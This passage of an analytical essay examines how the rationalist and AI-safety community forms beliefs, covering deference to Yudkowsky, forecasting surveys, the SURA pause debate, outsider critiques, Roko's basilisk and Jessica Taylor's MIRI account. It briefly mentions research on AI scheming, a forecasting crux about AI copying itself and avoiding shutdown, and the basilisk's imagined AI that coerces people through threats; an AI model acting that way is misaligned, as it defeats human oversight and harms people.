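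Two more examples depend on whether you accept other people's criticisms of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when, according to Garfinkel, the published case for it still had large gaps. He later relied on a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences will act as if it were maximising some quantity. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that almost any behaviour can be described that way, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI would do. Finally, Garfinkel complained that he could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had applied lessons from his failed forecasts to his current ones.

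Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best, and that he tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He argued that people should therefore give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel also admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, and put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%.

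### The replies to Garfinkel

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong strongly disliked the post. He compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The passage predicting AI by about 2008 or 2010 also calls the date "only a guess". Habryka didn't accept the 2008 debate as a failure, because he still expected AI progress to be sudden. He also thought he could write a more damaging post about any other leading effective altruist by choosing examples the same way.

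Habryka is right that you can't judge how often someone is wrong from a selection of their worst predictions. But as another commenter pointed out, a prediction stays on Yudkowsky's record even if he disowns it. The 2008 debate with Hanson is the most useful of Garfinkel's examples, because by then Yudkowsky was 29 and partway through writing the Sequences. Paul Christiano, one of the most respected alignment researchers, thought Hanson had come out of it better on how sudden progress would be.

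Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that too many people fixated on his views. But he objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just made fewer bold claims. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that exact probabilities mattered much less. So he would give the general direction of Yudkowsky's thinking more weight than almost anyone else's, after adjusting for the overconfidence.

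Shah replied that the probabilities matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend money. Suppose a donor is considering a project to stop an engineered pandemic from wiping out humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, the project is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the risk from AI. If the chance is below 50%, the project keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, which would still reduce the project's value by a factor of 20.

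Shah and Ngo are advising different people. A researcher choosing what to work on may need an original thinker more than an accurate forecaster. A donor, or a student deciding whether to give up a career in medicine, needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 95%, and an original thinker may not estimate that accurately.

Ngo also said that the EA community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that he found this shift more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. The shift is persuasive only if people moved because they examined the arguments or saw new evidence. If they moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, or trusted others who did, Ngo was counting Yudkowsky's opinion twice.

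After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's failures against the years Yudkowsky had spent thinking about AI, so his main claim needed more support than he had given it. He also said that he might drop the example about the theorem. But he still held that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that Yudkowsky's opinion influences people apart from his arguments. He said that the "dignity" essay caused a big reaction even though it contained no significant new arguments. That is reasonable evidence of such influence, though people in any field would take notice if its founder announced that he had given up hope.

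### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about their AI timelines, meaning their beliefs about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Respondents were asked to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most, and they could include themselves.

The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a long report that compared the computing power available for training AI with that of the human brain to estimate when AI might transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky (then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders) came next, well ahead of everyone else.

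On timelines, respondents relied on a small number of people, several of whom had similar views, rather than following "Yudkowsky above all". The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views were similar. A respondent who named all three may have thought they were consulting three sources when they were mostly consulting one. Few respondents deferred to the surveys of AI researchers outside the community. The research organisation Epoch, in its own weighting of forecasts, relied less on Cotra and more on the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety.

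The survey probably understates how much people defer. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because the community admires people who do. One said afterwards that they might have been too eager to claim an independent view, and that they really had a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them. This respondent had noticed that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates affected them, even though they would have given those forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time.

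The survey also can't settle the charge against Yudkowsky, because its question was about dates, and he has written that he considers naming particular years a harmful habit of mind. A question about the chance of catastrophe might have produced a very different list.

Yudkowsky's influence on how members think in general is also easy to overstate. Habryka says Yudkowsky deserves the most credit for the community's habit of putting probabilities on its beliefs. Others replied that Hanson was writing about prediction markets in the 1990s, and that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had published his research on expert forecasting before the Sequences began. One effective altruist said he learned the habit from Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan, and had never read the Sequences.

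### Why deferring can be sensible

The basic case for deference is that nobody has time to check everything. Forming a view on AI risk requires judging arguments about machine learning, economics, evolution and international politics, and no one is an expert in all of them. Garfinkel thought it reasonable for newcomers to give some weight to the opinions of people who have spent years on the subject, but he objected to giving one person's opinion too much weight. He suggested relying on the average opinion of thoughtful people who know the subject, though he added that this average might still overstate the risk, since people who find the risk convincing are more likely to study it.

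In the cascade model, someone who relied only on their own evidence would be right 70% of the time, while someone who defers and joins the cascade is right about 75% of the time. But deferring hurts the people who come later, because they never learn what evidence the followers had. So a member can be right to defer even though the community as a whole suffers from it.

Some of Yudkowsky's allies think effective altruists defer too much to respectable opinion. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, accused effective altruists of dismissing conclusions they disliked by appealing to "modest epistemology", the view that you should rarely trust your own judgement over that of other informed people. If Bensinger is right, deference may have made some members less alarmed than the arguments alone would have.

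The community's proposed remedy is for people to report their independent impression separately from their overall view. A researcher might say that she puts the risk at 10% based on the arguments she has examined, but acts as though it were 25% because people she respects are more worried. Her colleagues can then count the 10% as a separate judgement and ignore the 25%. In the model, Carol would announce that she accepts the claim but that her own evidence points against it. The fourth person would then learn what her evidence showed, which would prevent the cascade.

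People find it hard in practice to separate their own impressions from their colleagues' views. Someone who has lived among AI safety researchers for five years may be unable to say what they would think if they hadn't. Two people who learned the subject from the same essays may report separate impressions that rest on the same evidence. Ngo pointed out that listeners also tend to punish people who report their own impressions. Such people sound more extreme than those who have moderated their views to fit their colleagues', so a community that rewards people for sounding balanced will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

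Some members do disagree publicly with those around them. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, published a list of points on which her impressions differed from her colleagues', *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thought they worried far too much about over-regulating AI, given how much worse it would be to regulate too little. She also doubted that a pause in AI development would last for ever, and thought it fairly safe to involve the public. On the second point she admitted that she might be missing something. The post had a score of 398 on LessWrong, so readers evidently did not mind the disagreement.

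### The argument over "Against SURA"

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 tested how far the community would follow Scott Alexander. In his LessWrong post "Against SURA", he objected to companies, countries or individual employees stopping unilaterally. He preferred a global pause, which he called Plan A, but thought it would probably fail. He expected a large share of the futures in which humanity survives to come from Plan C, in which the race continues and the most careful companies try to win it safely. If those companies stopped or their most worried employees resigned, he argued, people who cared less about the danger would be left to carry out Plan C.

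Alexander believed he was arguing against a consensus among rationalists and effective altruists. The replies were quick and critical. Mowshowitz accepted that Plan A might well fail and that people should prepare for that, which he called Alexander's strongest point. But he thought many of the actions Alexander criticised would help with both plans, and that moderate calls for companies to stop would probably also improve the chances of Plan C.

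A day later, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he described a company that stops its research into more capable AI, moves the staff to safety and product work, and restarts the research if its rivals do not follow. Such a company would give its rivals a chance to stop without permanently conceding the race to them. Irving also thought that Alexander had made the alternative sound too simple, because a promise to pause only if others do requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

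Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote the most personal reply. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he said he had counted Alexander among his "top-five heroes" since he was a teenager. He then used against Alexander one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin argued that racing to build a powerful AI first belongs in the second group, since every competitor can tell themselves they are the good guys. He thought AI circles in the Bay Area had begun to look after a small coalition of insiders when they should be seeking terms everyone could accept.

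Alexander replied on X that he still wanted a mutual pause, but rejected giving up when the other side refuses to agree. He wrote that he hates war, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, found these comparisons misleading. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he asked readers to imagine that drug cartels are planning to overthrow the Mexican government, and that a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In his analogy, a government that had stopped the cartels would not reward the citizens.

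This is hard to reconcile with Han's picture of a community that craves Alexander's approval. Alexander's critics included a longtime admirer and a member of the team that runs the site where he posted. They gave detailed reasons, and LessWrong's readers gave Irving's reply a score of 438. Pace worried that the number of attacks might matter more than their quality, and wrote that he did not want to win "because of the volume of missives".

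But most of the people involved were already well known in the community, and a reader who sided with Mowshowitz or Irving against Alexander may have preferred one trusted writer to another. The scores can't show which readers had thought it through, because a vote, like Carol's announcement, shows what someone decided but not why. LessWrong also gives more weight to the votes of established users. The dispute was also about what to do, and nearly all the participants agreed that AI might kill everyone. Buterin came closest to an exception. He had only "medium confidence" in his own argument, and he thought anyone surer than that about where AI is going was "totally crazy".

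## Whether outsiders and critics get a hearing

The dispute over SURA showed that people who fear AI are willing to criticise one another. But people who don't share that fear, or who think other harms from AI matter more, may still go unheard if the community is an epistemic bubble, or be dismissed if it is an echo chamber.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The main academic study of how the community produces knowledge is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. The five worked together at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to AI safety, and 80,000 Hours, a careers website for effective altruists.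 They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe four activities that sustain this community. Career advice and web forums bring people in. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, takes a job at an AI company and spends free time reading forum posts about how to make language models safer. Forecasting produces estimates of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Research papers, many of which go online without peer review, let members build quickly on one another's work. Prize competitions pay people to work on problems chosen by the community's funders.

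Open Philanthropy also paid for criticism in 2023, through a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. It awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each. One went to an essay that argued from low interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform or end the world within 30 years. The other went to an essay criticizing an analogy with human evolution that MIRI uses to argue that AI will suddenly escape its training. But both essays had already appeared on the community's own forums, so the contest is better evidence of how the community treats its own dissenters than of how it treats outsiders.

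The study's main weakness is that it doesn't compare the community with any other group. It deliberately leaves out parallel groups, including the AI ethics researchers who often oppose the community. Every academic field has career ladders, a canon, prizes and people who cite their friends, so the four activities explain how AI safety grew but can't show that it is more closed than economics or cancer research. Because the study starts from a funder, it also includes people who may not share the funder's beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast discussion, Ahmed says that some recipients of FTX money were computer science professors who used it to get out of a term's teaching and never looked into the ideas behind the funding.

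More seriously, she says in the same discussion that she and her colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, or to play it down. If five organisations hide their common origin, an outsider who hears from all of them can't take it into account. Ahmed does not think the members are cynical, though. She told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed for a separate study of alignment researchers struck her as very earnest, and some did not consider themselves effective altruists.

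When someone posted a link to the study on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't work out the main point, the person who posted the link said it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody discussed the study's claims. Many links get little attention, so this was hardly hostile, but Garfinkel, a member of the community who wrote in its style, got long replies to his critique of Yudkowsky from some of the best-known people in the field.

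Ahmed has since become more worried that the public no longer hears from anyone outside AI safety. One of her talks was subtitled "AI Safety and the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture" (Science & Justice Research Center, *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself*, 2025). In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and that readers may take their views for the consensus among experts. "Monoculture" is too strong a word for people whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 5% to 95%, though it better describes the omissions they share.

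### Two fields that rarely write together

What the AI safety community leaves out depends on what it thinks AI safety is. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that most AI safety researchers would probably say their field tries to prevent harm from AI. By that definition it should include work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, but in practice many researchers treat these subjects as marginal and reserve the name for catastrophes. The boundary affects whose papers a newcomer reads and whom a government invites as an expert. There is nothing wrong with specialising in catastrophe, but calling that specialty "AI safety" gives one part of the field the name of the whole.

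The best measurement of the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics terms (such as "algorithmic bias"), then used a language model to remove those that were not mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and just 609 matched both.

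Roytburg and Miller then drew two networks. One linked coauthors and left out anyone with only one paper. The other linked papers that shared an author.

| | Links between authors | Links between papers |
|---|---|---|
| All links that stay within one camp | 83.1% | 71.2% |
| Links involving safety that stay within safety | 73.5% | 46.5% |
| Links involving ethics that stay within ethics | 68.2% | 61.6% |

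The top row is higher than the others because a link between the camps lowers the figure for each camp but is counted only once in the total. The camps are of similar size, so if researchers ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, about half the links would stay within a camp. The actual figure is 83%, so the divide is substantial. It is also roughly symmetrical, since safety researchers keep to themselves slightly more than ethics researchers do, but ethics papers are more insular than safety papers.

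A few people connect the two camps, but most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one would do so even if the camps did not exist. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88%. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figures were still 53% and 86%.

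The distances between researchers also support this. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. But such a chain connects only 15.0% of pairs who both work on ethics. On this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which suggests that they are scattered more than they are cut off from safety researchers.

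Two features of the study's method limit what it can show about rationalists. About half of the authors with two or more papers (2,328 of 4,564) had used terms from both lists. The percentages in the table fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to have left these people out or assigned each of them to one group. The study also covers conference papers but not the forums and preprints where the AI safety community does much of its work. Many of its "safety" authors are academics who study how to stop people tricking chatbots, and they may be unfamiliar with the Sequences.

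### How open the critics are

The critics have also shut out outsiders to some extent. The study by Ahmed and her colleagues and "The TESCREAL Bundle" by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of First Monday. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in the AI industry that were proving hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had told some contributors not to name power, or complained that their papers were too negative about the research community. So the contributors reviewed one another's work, in what Metcalf called a "supportive peer review process".

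Two of the most influential academic critiques of the AI safety community were therefore reviewed by fellow critics, an arrangement those critics would find suspicious on LessWrong. In both cases, people set up their own venues for much the same reason, believing that established ones would not give them a fair hearing. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its authors felt alienated among computer scientists and looked for "intellectually safe environments". They found one in a group of critical scholars based at Stanford's school of education, where one author led a discussion of Gebru and Torres's paper. They wondered afterwards why the group had felt so much better than their own field.

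Some critics refuse to debate at all. Metcalf said the TESCREAL vision was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong", and Burrell would not offer a rival utopia because she rejects the idea that the future needs one grand plan. Their refusal is defensible, since nobody has to accept an opponent's terms. But if a rationalist dismissed Gebru in Metcalf's words, people who say the community does not listen would cite it as a leading example.

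Differences in method also keep researchers apart. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Nearly all agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. But technical researchers valued interviews, surveys and experiments with human subjects less than others did, and worked with other disciplines less often. Most respondents came from a conference set up to bring the safety and ethics camps together, so the divide is probably wider elsewhere. Someone trained to trust only benchmarks may ignore a sociologist because of that training rather than ideology.

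### The price of leaving academia

AI safety researchers had good reasons to build their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an essay by the journalist Celia Ford, reports that until recently most academics thought them "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares the academics' suspicion to what you feel towards someone trying to recruit you to their religion. University departments also could not afford to train the largest models, and peer review was too slow for people who expected superhuman AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

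In Ford's account, researchers gained speed and open discussion but lost outside scrutiny. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal computations do, keep reinventing methods that academics already have.

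Ford also cites a group of scientists who compare research on AI "scheming" with the ape language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers who badly wanted chimpanzees to talk read too much into their signs. The scientists warn that a small set of authors who already expect AI to turn on people could make the same mistake. They take the risk of scheming seriously, so they want better experiments.

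Ford notes that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to the field she is criticising. That it pays for such an essay suggests it is not trying hard to silence critics, though it is awkward that even the criticism depends on its money.

Readers replying in Transformer say much of this is a few years out of date. One points out that organisations now advertise AI safety courses on LinkedIn instead of recruiting only among rationalists. Another says that most people who go through MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a major conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has worked hard to bring in traditional academics. The rapid growth of safety research at the main AI conferences supports them. One reader doubts that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Ford doesn't attempt that comparison, but the case for outside checks doesn't depend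 on it, because a field whose members say one mistake could kill everyone needs more checking than an ordinary one.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) starts from the premise that safety research needs different standards of evidence from most AI research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, while safety researchers have to show that a system will never do certain things, even in rare conditions and even if it conceals its behavior. A 99.9% success rate is excellent evidence of capability but may be worthless as evidence of safety, because the failures are what matter. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that funders, journals and companies could use to score research. The principles include independent verification, systematic attempts to break each claim, and a register of what remains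 uncertain.

In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie both proposed the code and did all the scoring. The test is also harsh on new papers, which nobody may have had time to replicate. But authors can ask an outside team to attack a result before they publish it, and none of the ten papers reported this.

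### A critic who changed his mind

The community's defenders can cite Holden Karnofsky as a critic who got a thorough hearing. In May 2012 Karnofsky, then running GiveWell with his co-founder, posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong. He explained at length why he would not recommend donating to the institute, which later became MIRI.

Karnofsky's main objection was that the institute's plan seemed dangerous in itself. The institute hoped to prove mathematically that a superhuman AI had safe goals and then let it act, and he thought any error in the theory could be fatal. He suggested building a "tool" instead of an "agent". Google Maps finds the best route and shows it to you but does not drive the car, and a very powerful AI might work the same way. He also criticised the institute's staff, saying that few accomplished outsiders endorsed their work, that they had produced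 little that anyone could test, and that they seemed to think themselves more rational than their achievements justified.

The post became one of the highest-scoring in the site's history. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, thanked Karnofsky and accepted much of his criticism of how it was run, and Yudkowsky replied at length to his argument about tools. Events since have partly supported both men on that question. The first very capable language models behaved like Karnofsky's tools, answering questions and leaving people to act on the answers. Companies then turned them into agents because customers find agents more useful.

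By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind, and he wrote publicly about why. He now thought that AI might transform the world within decades, that the danger was serious and neglected, and that he had underrated the people who had warned him. As head of Open Philanthropy, he made AI risk a priority. The organization gave MIRI $500,000 that year and OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Open Philanthropy disclosed alongside the OpenAI grant that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. A friendly reader would say that the arguments changed this former sceptic's mind, while a hostile one would point to his personal ties to people who already accepted them.

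Some evidence can help distinguish persuasion from capture. Someone who was persuaded should be able to say which of their old objections failed, in terms a stranger can check, and should still disagree where the case is weak. Karnofsky does fairly well on both counts. He published his reasons, and when Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI, it also published its reviewers' low opinion of much of MIRI's research. The money went from him to the community, so the community can't have bought his agreement. The timing of his friendships is less helpful, because he grew closer to these people over the same years in which he came to agree with them, so the friendships could have influenced him.

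That makes his conversion weaker evidence for everyone else, even if he was right. Suppose a sceptic who studies the arguments from a distance has a 30% chance of accepting them if they are sound and a 5% chance if they are not. A conversion then multiplies the odds that they are sound by six. If the sceptic also spends years among believers, those chances might rise to 60% and 40%, and a conversion would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

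People also remember converts best. A computer scientist who spends a month on the arguments and finds them unconvincing rarely writes about it. To learn how persuasive the arguments are, someone would have to record what a group of sceptics believed, present the strongest arguments to them and count how many did not change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024) reports an experiment run in the spring of 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found. The organisers recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half not. The worried participants were all specialists in AI or related risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. For eight weeks both groups read each other's arguments, debated them online and looked for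 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the worried group still thought catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. Neither group had given the other's opinion much weight in revising its own, which is the opposite of the deference critics usually complain about.

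The organisers did not find that the two sides had misunderstood each other, and they found little in the near future that would settle the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

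The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed and the burden of proof. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt, and wanted very strong evidence before predicting something that had never happened. The worried participants thought that building machines more capable than people was so unusual that the past was a poor guide.

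The sceptics spent weeks on the argument and moved by 0.02 percentage points, which counts against the common rationalist suspicion that sceptics disagree because they have not understood it. The results also count against critics' frequent suspicion that believers have never met a competent opponent, since these believers met eleven and moved only from 25% to 20%. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so ordinary readers might be easier to persuade. Open Philanthropy funded the project, though it is hard to see how the result served its interests.

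## Whether the belief harms the people who hold it

The worried participants were almost as afraid of AI after eight weeks of arguing with sceptics, and critics say that living with such a fear damages people's mental health. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent opponent of AI doomers, collects the critics' arguments in her essay "The Rationality Trap" (2025). The best-known evidence is anecdotal, and the oldest of it concerns a thought experiment.

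### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent AI might one day torture people for not helping to create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it supposedly put you in danger.

Roko relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, you would win the following.

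| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| You defect | $15 | $1 |

Whatever the other player does, you win more by defecting. Under the standard theory, both players therefore defect and get $1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. You will then get either $10 each or $1 each, so you should cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that accounts for such links between agents, even agents who live at different times.

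Roko applied this to people and a future AI.

1. A benevolent superhuman AI could do enormous good, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. It can't change the past, but people alive now can try to predict what it will do.
3. If it were going to punish everyone who knew about existential risk and didn't give all their spare income to reducing it, anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to give.
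4. The threat works only on people who foresee it, so learning of it makes you a target.

Roko was arguing against building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, though outsiders often assume he was trying to frighten people into donating.

Most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped create it or not, and torturing those who didn't would waste resources. Even an AI that used Yudkowsky's theory would do best if people believed its threat and it never had to act on it. Someone who has vaguely imagined a superintelligence also can't predict its choices as an exact copy could. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes the people who did help.

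Yudkowsky did not believe the argument either, but he called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to spare other people the same. He also thought imagining such blackmail in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to go through with it. He later said that Roko's version was obviously wrong, but that he had worried about variants nobody had thought of yet. He also said that yelling at Roko had been very foolish.

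The ban lasted about five years and made the idea famous. Members could not discuss the basilisk on their own site, so for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki, whose editors took the deletion as proof that members believed it. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Elon Musk and the singer Grimes later started dating after bonding over a joke about it.

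Reports of distress grew as the story spread. Roko had mentioned one anonymous person with nightmares. Slate's article reported Yudkowsky as saying that several users had had nightmares and been close to breakdown. Critics still repeat this, for example in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. But LessWrong cites Gwern, a long-standing user, who thought only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. Some members still handle it with care. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post on the site, warns anxious readers near the start that they may want to stop and come back when they are calmer.

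The idea probably frightened a handful of people badly. But what they feared was much more like hell than extinction, so the episode is poor evidence of how expecting extinction affects people.

### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor turned down a job at Google to do alignment research at MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she posted *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation that aimed to save the world, had just described the harm she suffered there. Taylor argued that most of the same things had happened around MIRI and CFAR.

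In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She had been taking psychedelic drugs as part of an attempt to fix several psychological problems at once. She spent a week or two in a psychiatric hospital and another two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterward. During the psychosis she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world. For several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt the people around her.

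She connected these beliefs to her work. By her account, MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner in 2017, and the institute became so secretive that researchers were not supposed to ask each other about their projects. She was discouraged from publishing a blog post about when AI would arrive, on the grounds that an open discussion among rationalists might make it arrive sooner. When she doubted that AGI was close, someone in the community told her that she must think she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. (Yudkowsky, she added, would strongly reject that way of arguing.)

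It was harder for Taylor to step back because she spent most of her free time with people from the community. They spent much of that time "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix flaws in their thinking. She wrote that people with power usually debugged those without it, and that at CFAR these sessions got mixed up with disputes about who should stay in the organisation. She asked whether it was any surprise that, after more than a year of being encouraged to think a blog post might destroy the world, she came to believe she could destroy it with her thoughts.

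Taylor counted at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. She also linked two suicides in the wider Berkeley community to extreme guilt and attempts at self-improvement. But she did not think "cult" was the most useful word, since ordinary companies can also do serious psychological damage. She also did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

### The dispute over what caused it

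In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, instead blamed the influence of a man who once ran MIRI and had since turned against it. Alexander wrote that Taylor had belonged to this man's circle, and that most or all of the people who became psychotic had links to it or to an offshoot. He said the man urged people to free themselves from a corrupt society through harrowing conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelics. Alexander did not think the man caused psychosis on purpose, and admitted he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims.

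The man disputed this, and Alexander added an update after speaking to him. They agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network. Alexander still suspected that the man had unwittingly contributed to them through his ideas, but the man denied it.

Taylor answered in December with *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Before she talked much with the man, she had started taking psychedelics and already felt that colleagues were behaving harmfully. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew him well said that he was not the main cause. A third said that a fixation on him had helped bring on their psychosis, but that they had hardly ever spoken to him. Taylor also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic and had little to do with him. She guessed, with great uncertainty, that Yudkowsky and Soares had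 each contributed more than he had, though she thought the structure of the place mattered more than any individual.

Taylor also said that her job at MIRI had required her to consider whether someone might cause a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. MIRI's researchers thought this unlikely but bad enough to matter, and she saw her delusion of having created hell as a natural extension of that work.

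Soares, whom Taylor had named in her first post, replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood. She had described him as saying that "we" must carry out a particular plan to save the world. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI, and that he had offered the plan as an example, without much confidence that it would work. He recalled frequent misunderstandings of this kind before she left.

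Other people who had worked there gave mixed accounts. One agreed that people at MIRI considered the organization, and Yudkowsky in particular, exceptionally important, but did not remember any ban on knowing roughly what colleagues were doing. A former CFAR employee, answering another critic, said that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there.

Readers seem to have found Alexander persuasive. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented, but by December it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Some readers may have trusted him because he was a psychiatrist or because of his reputation, since few could have known enough about the people involved to judge his explanation themselves.

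Whether the number of cases was unusual depends on what you count. Roughly 1% of American adults are inpatients for mental health care in any given year. A circle of 150 people would therefore produce four or five such patients in three years even if nothing was wrong with it, which is about as many hospital stays as Taylor reported in her first post. Psychosis is much rarer. About 27 people in 100,000 have a first episode each year, so the expected number in the same circle over three years is

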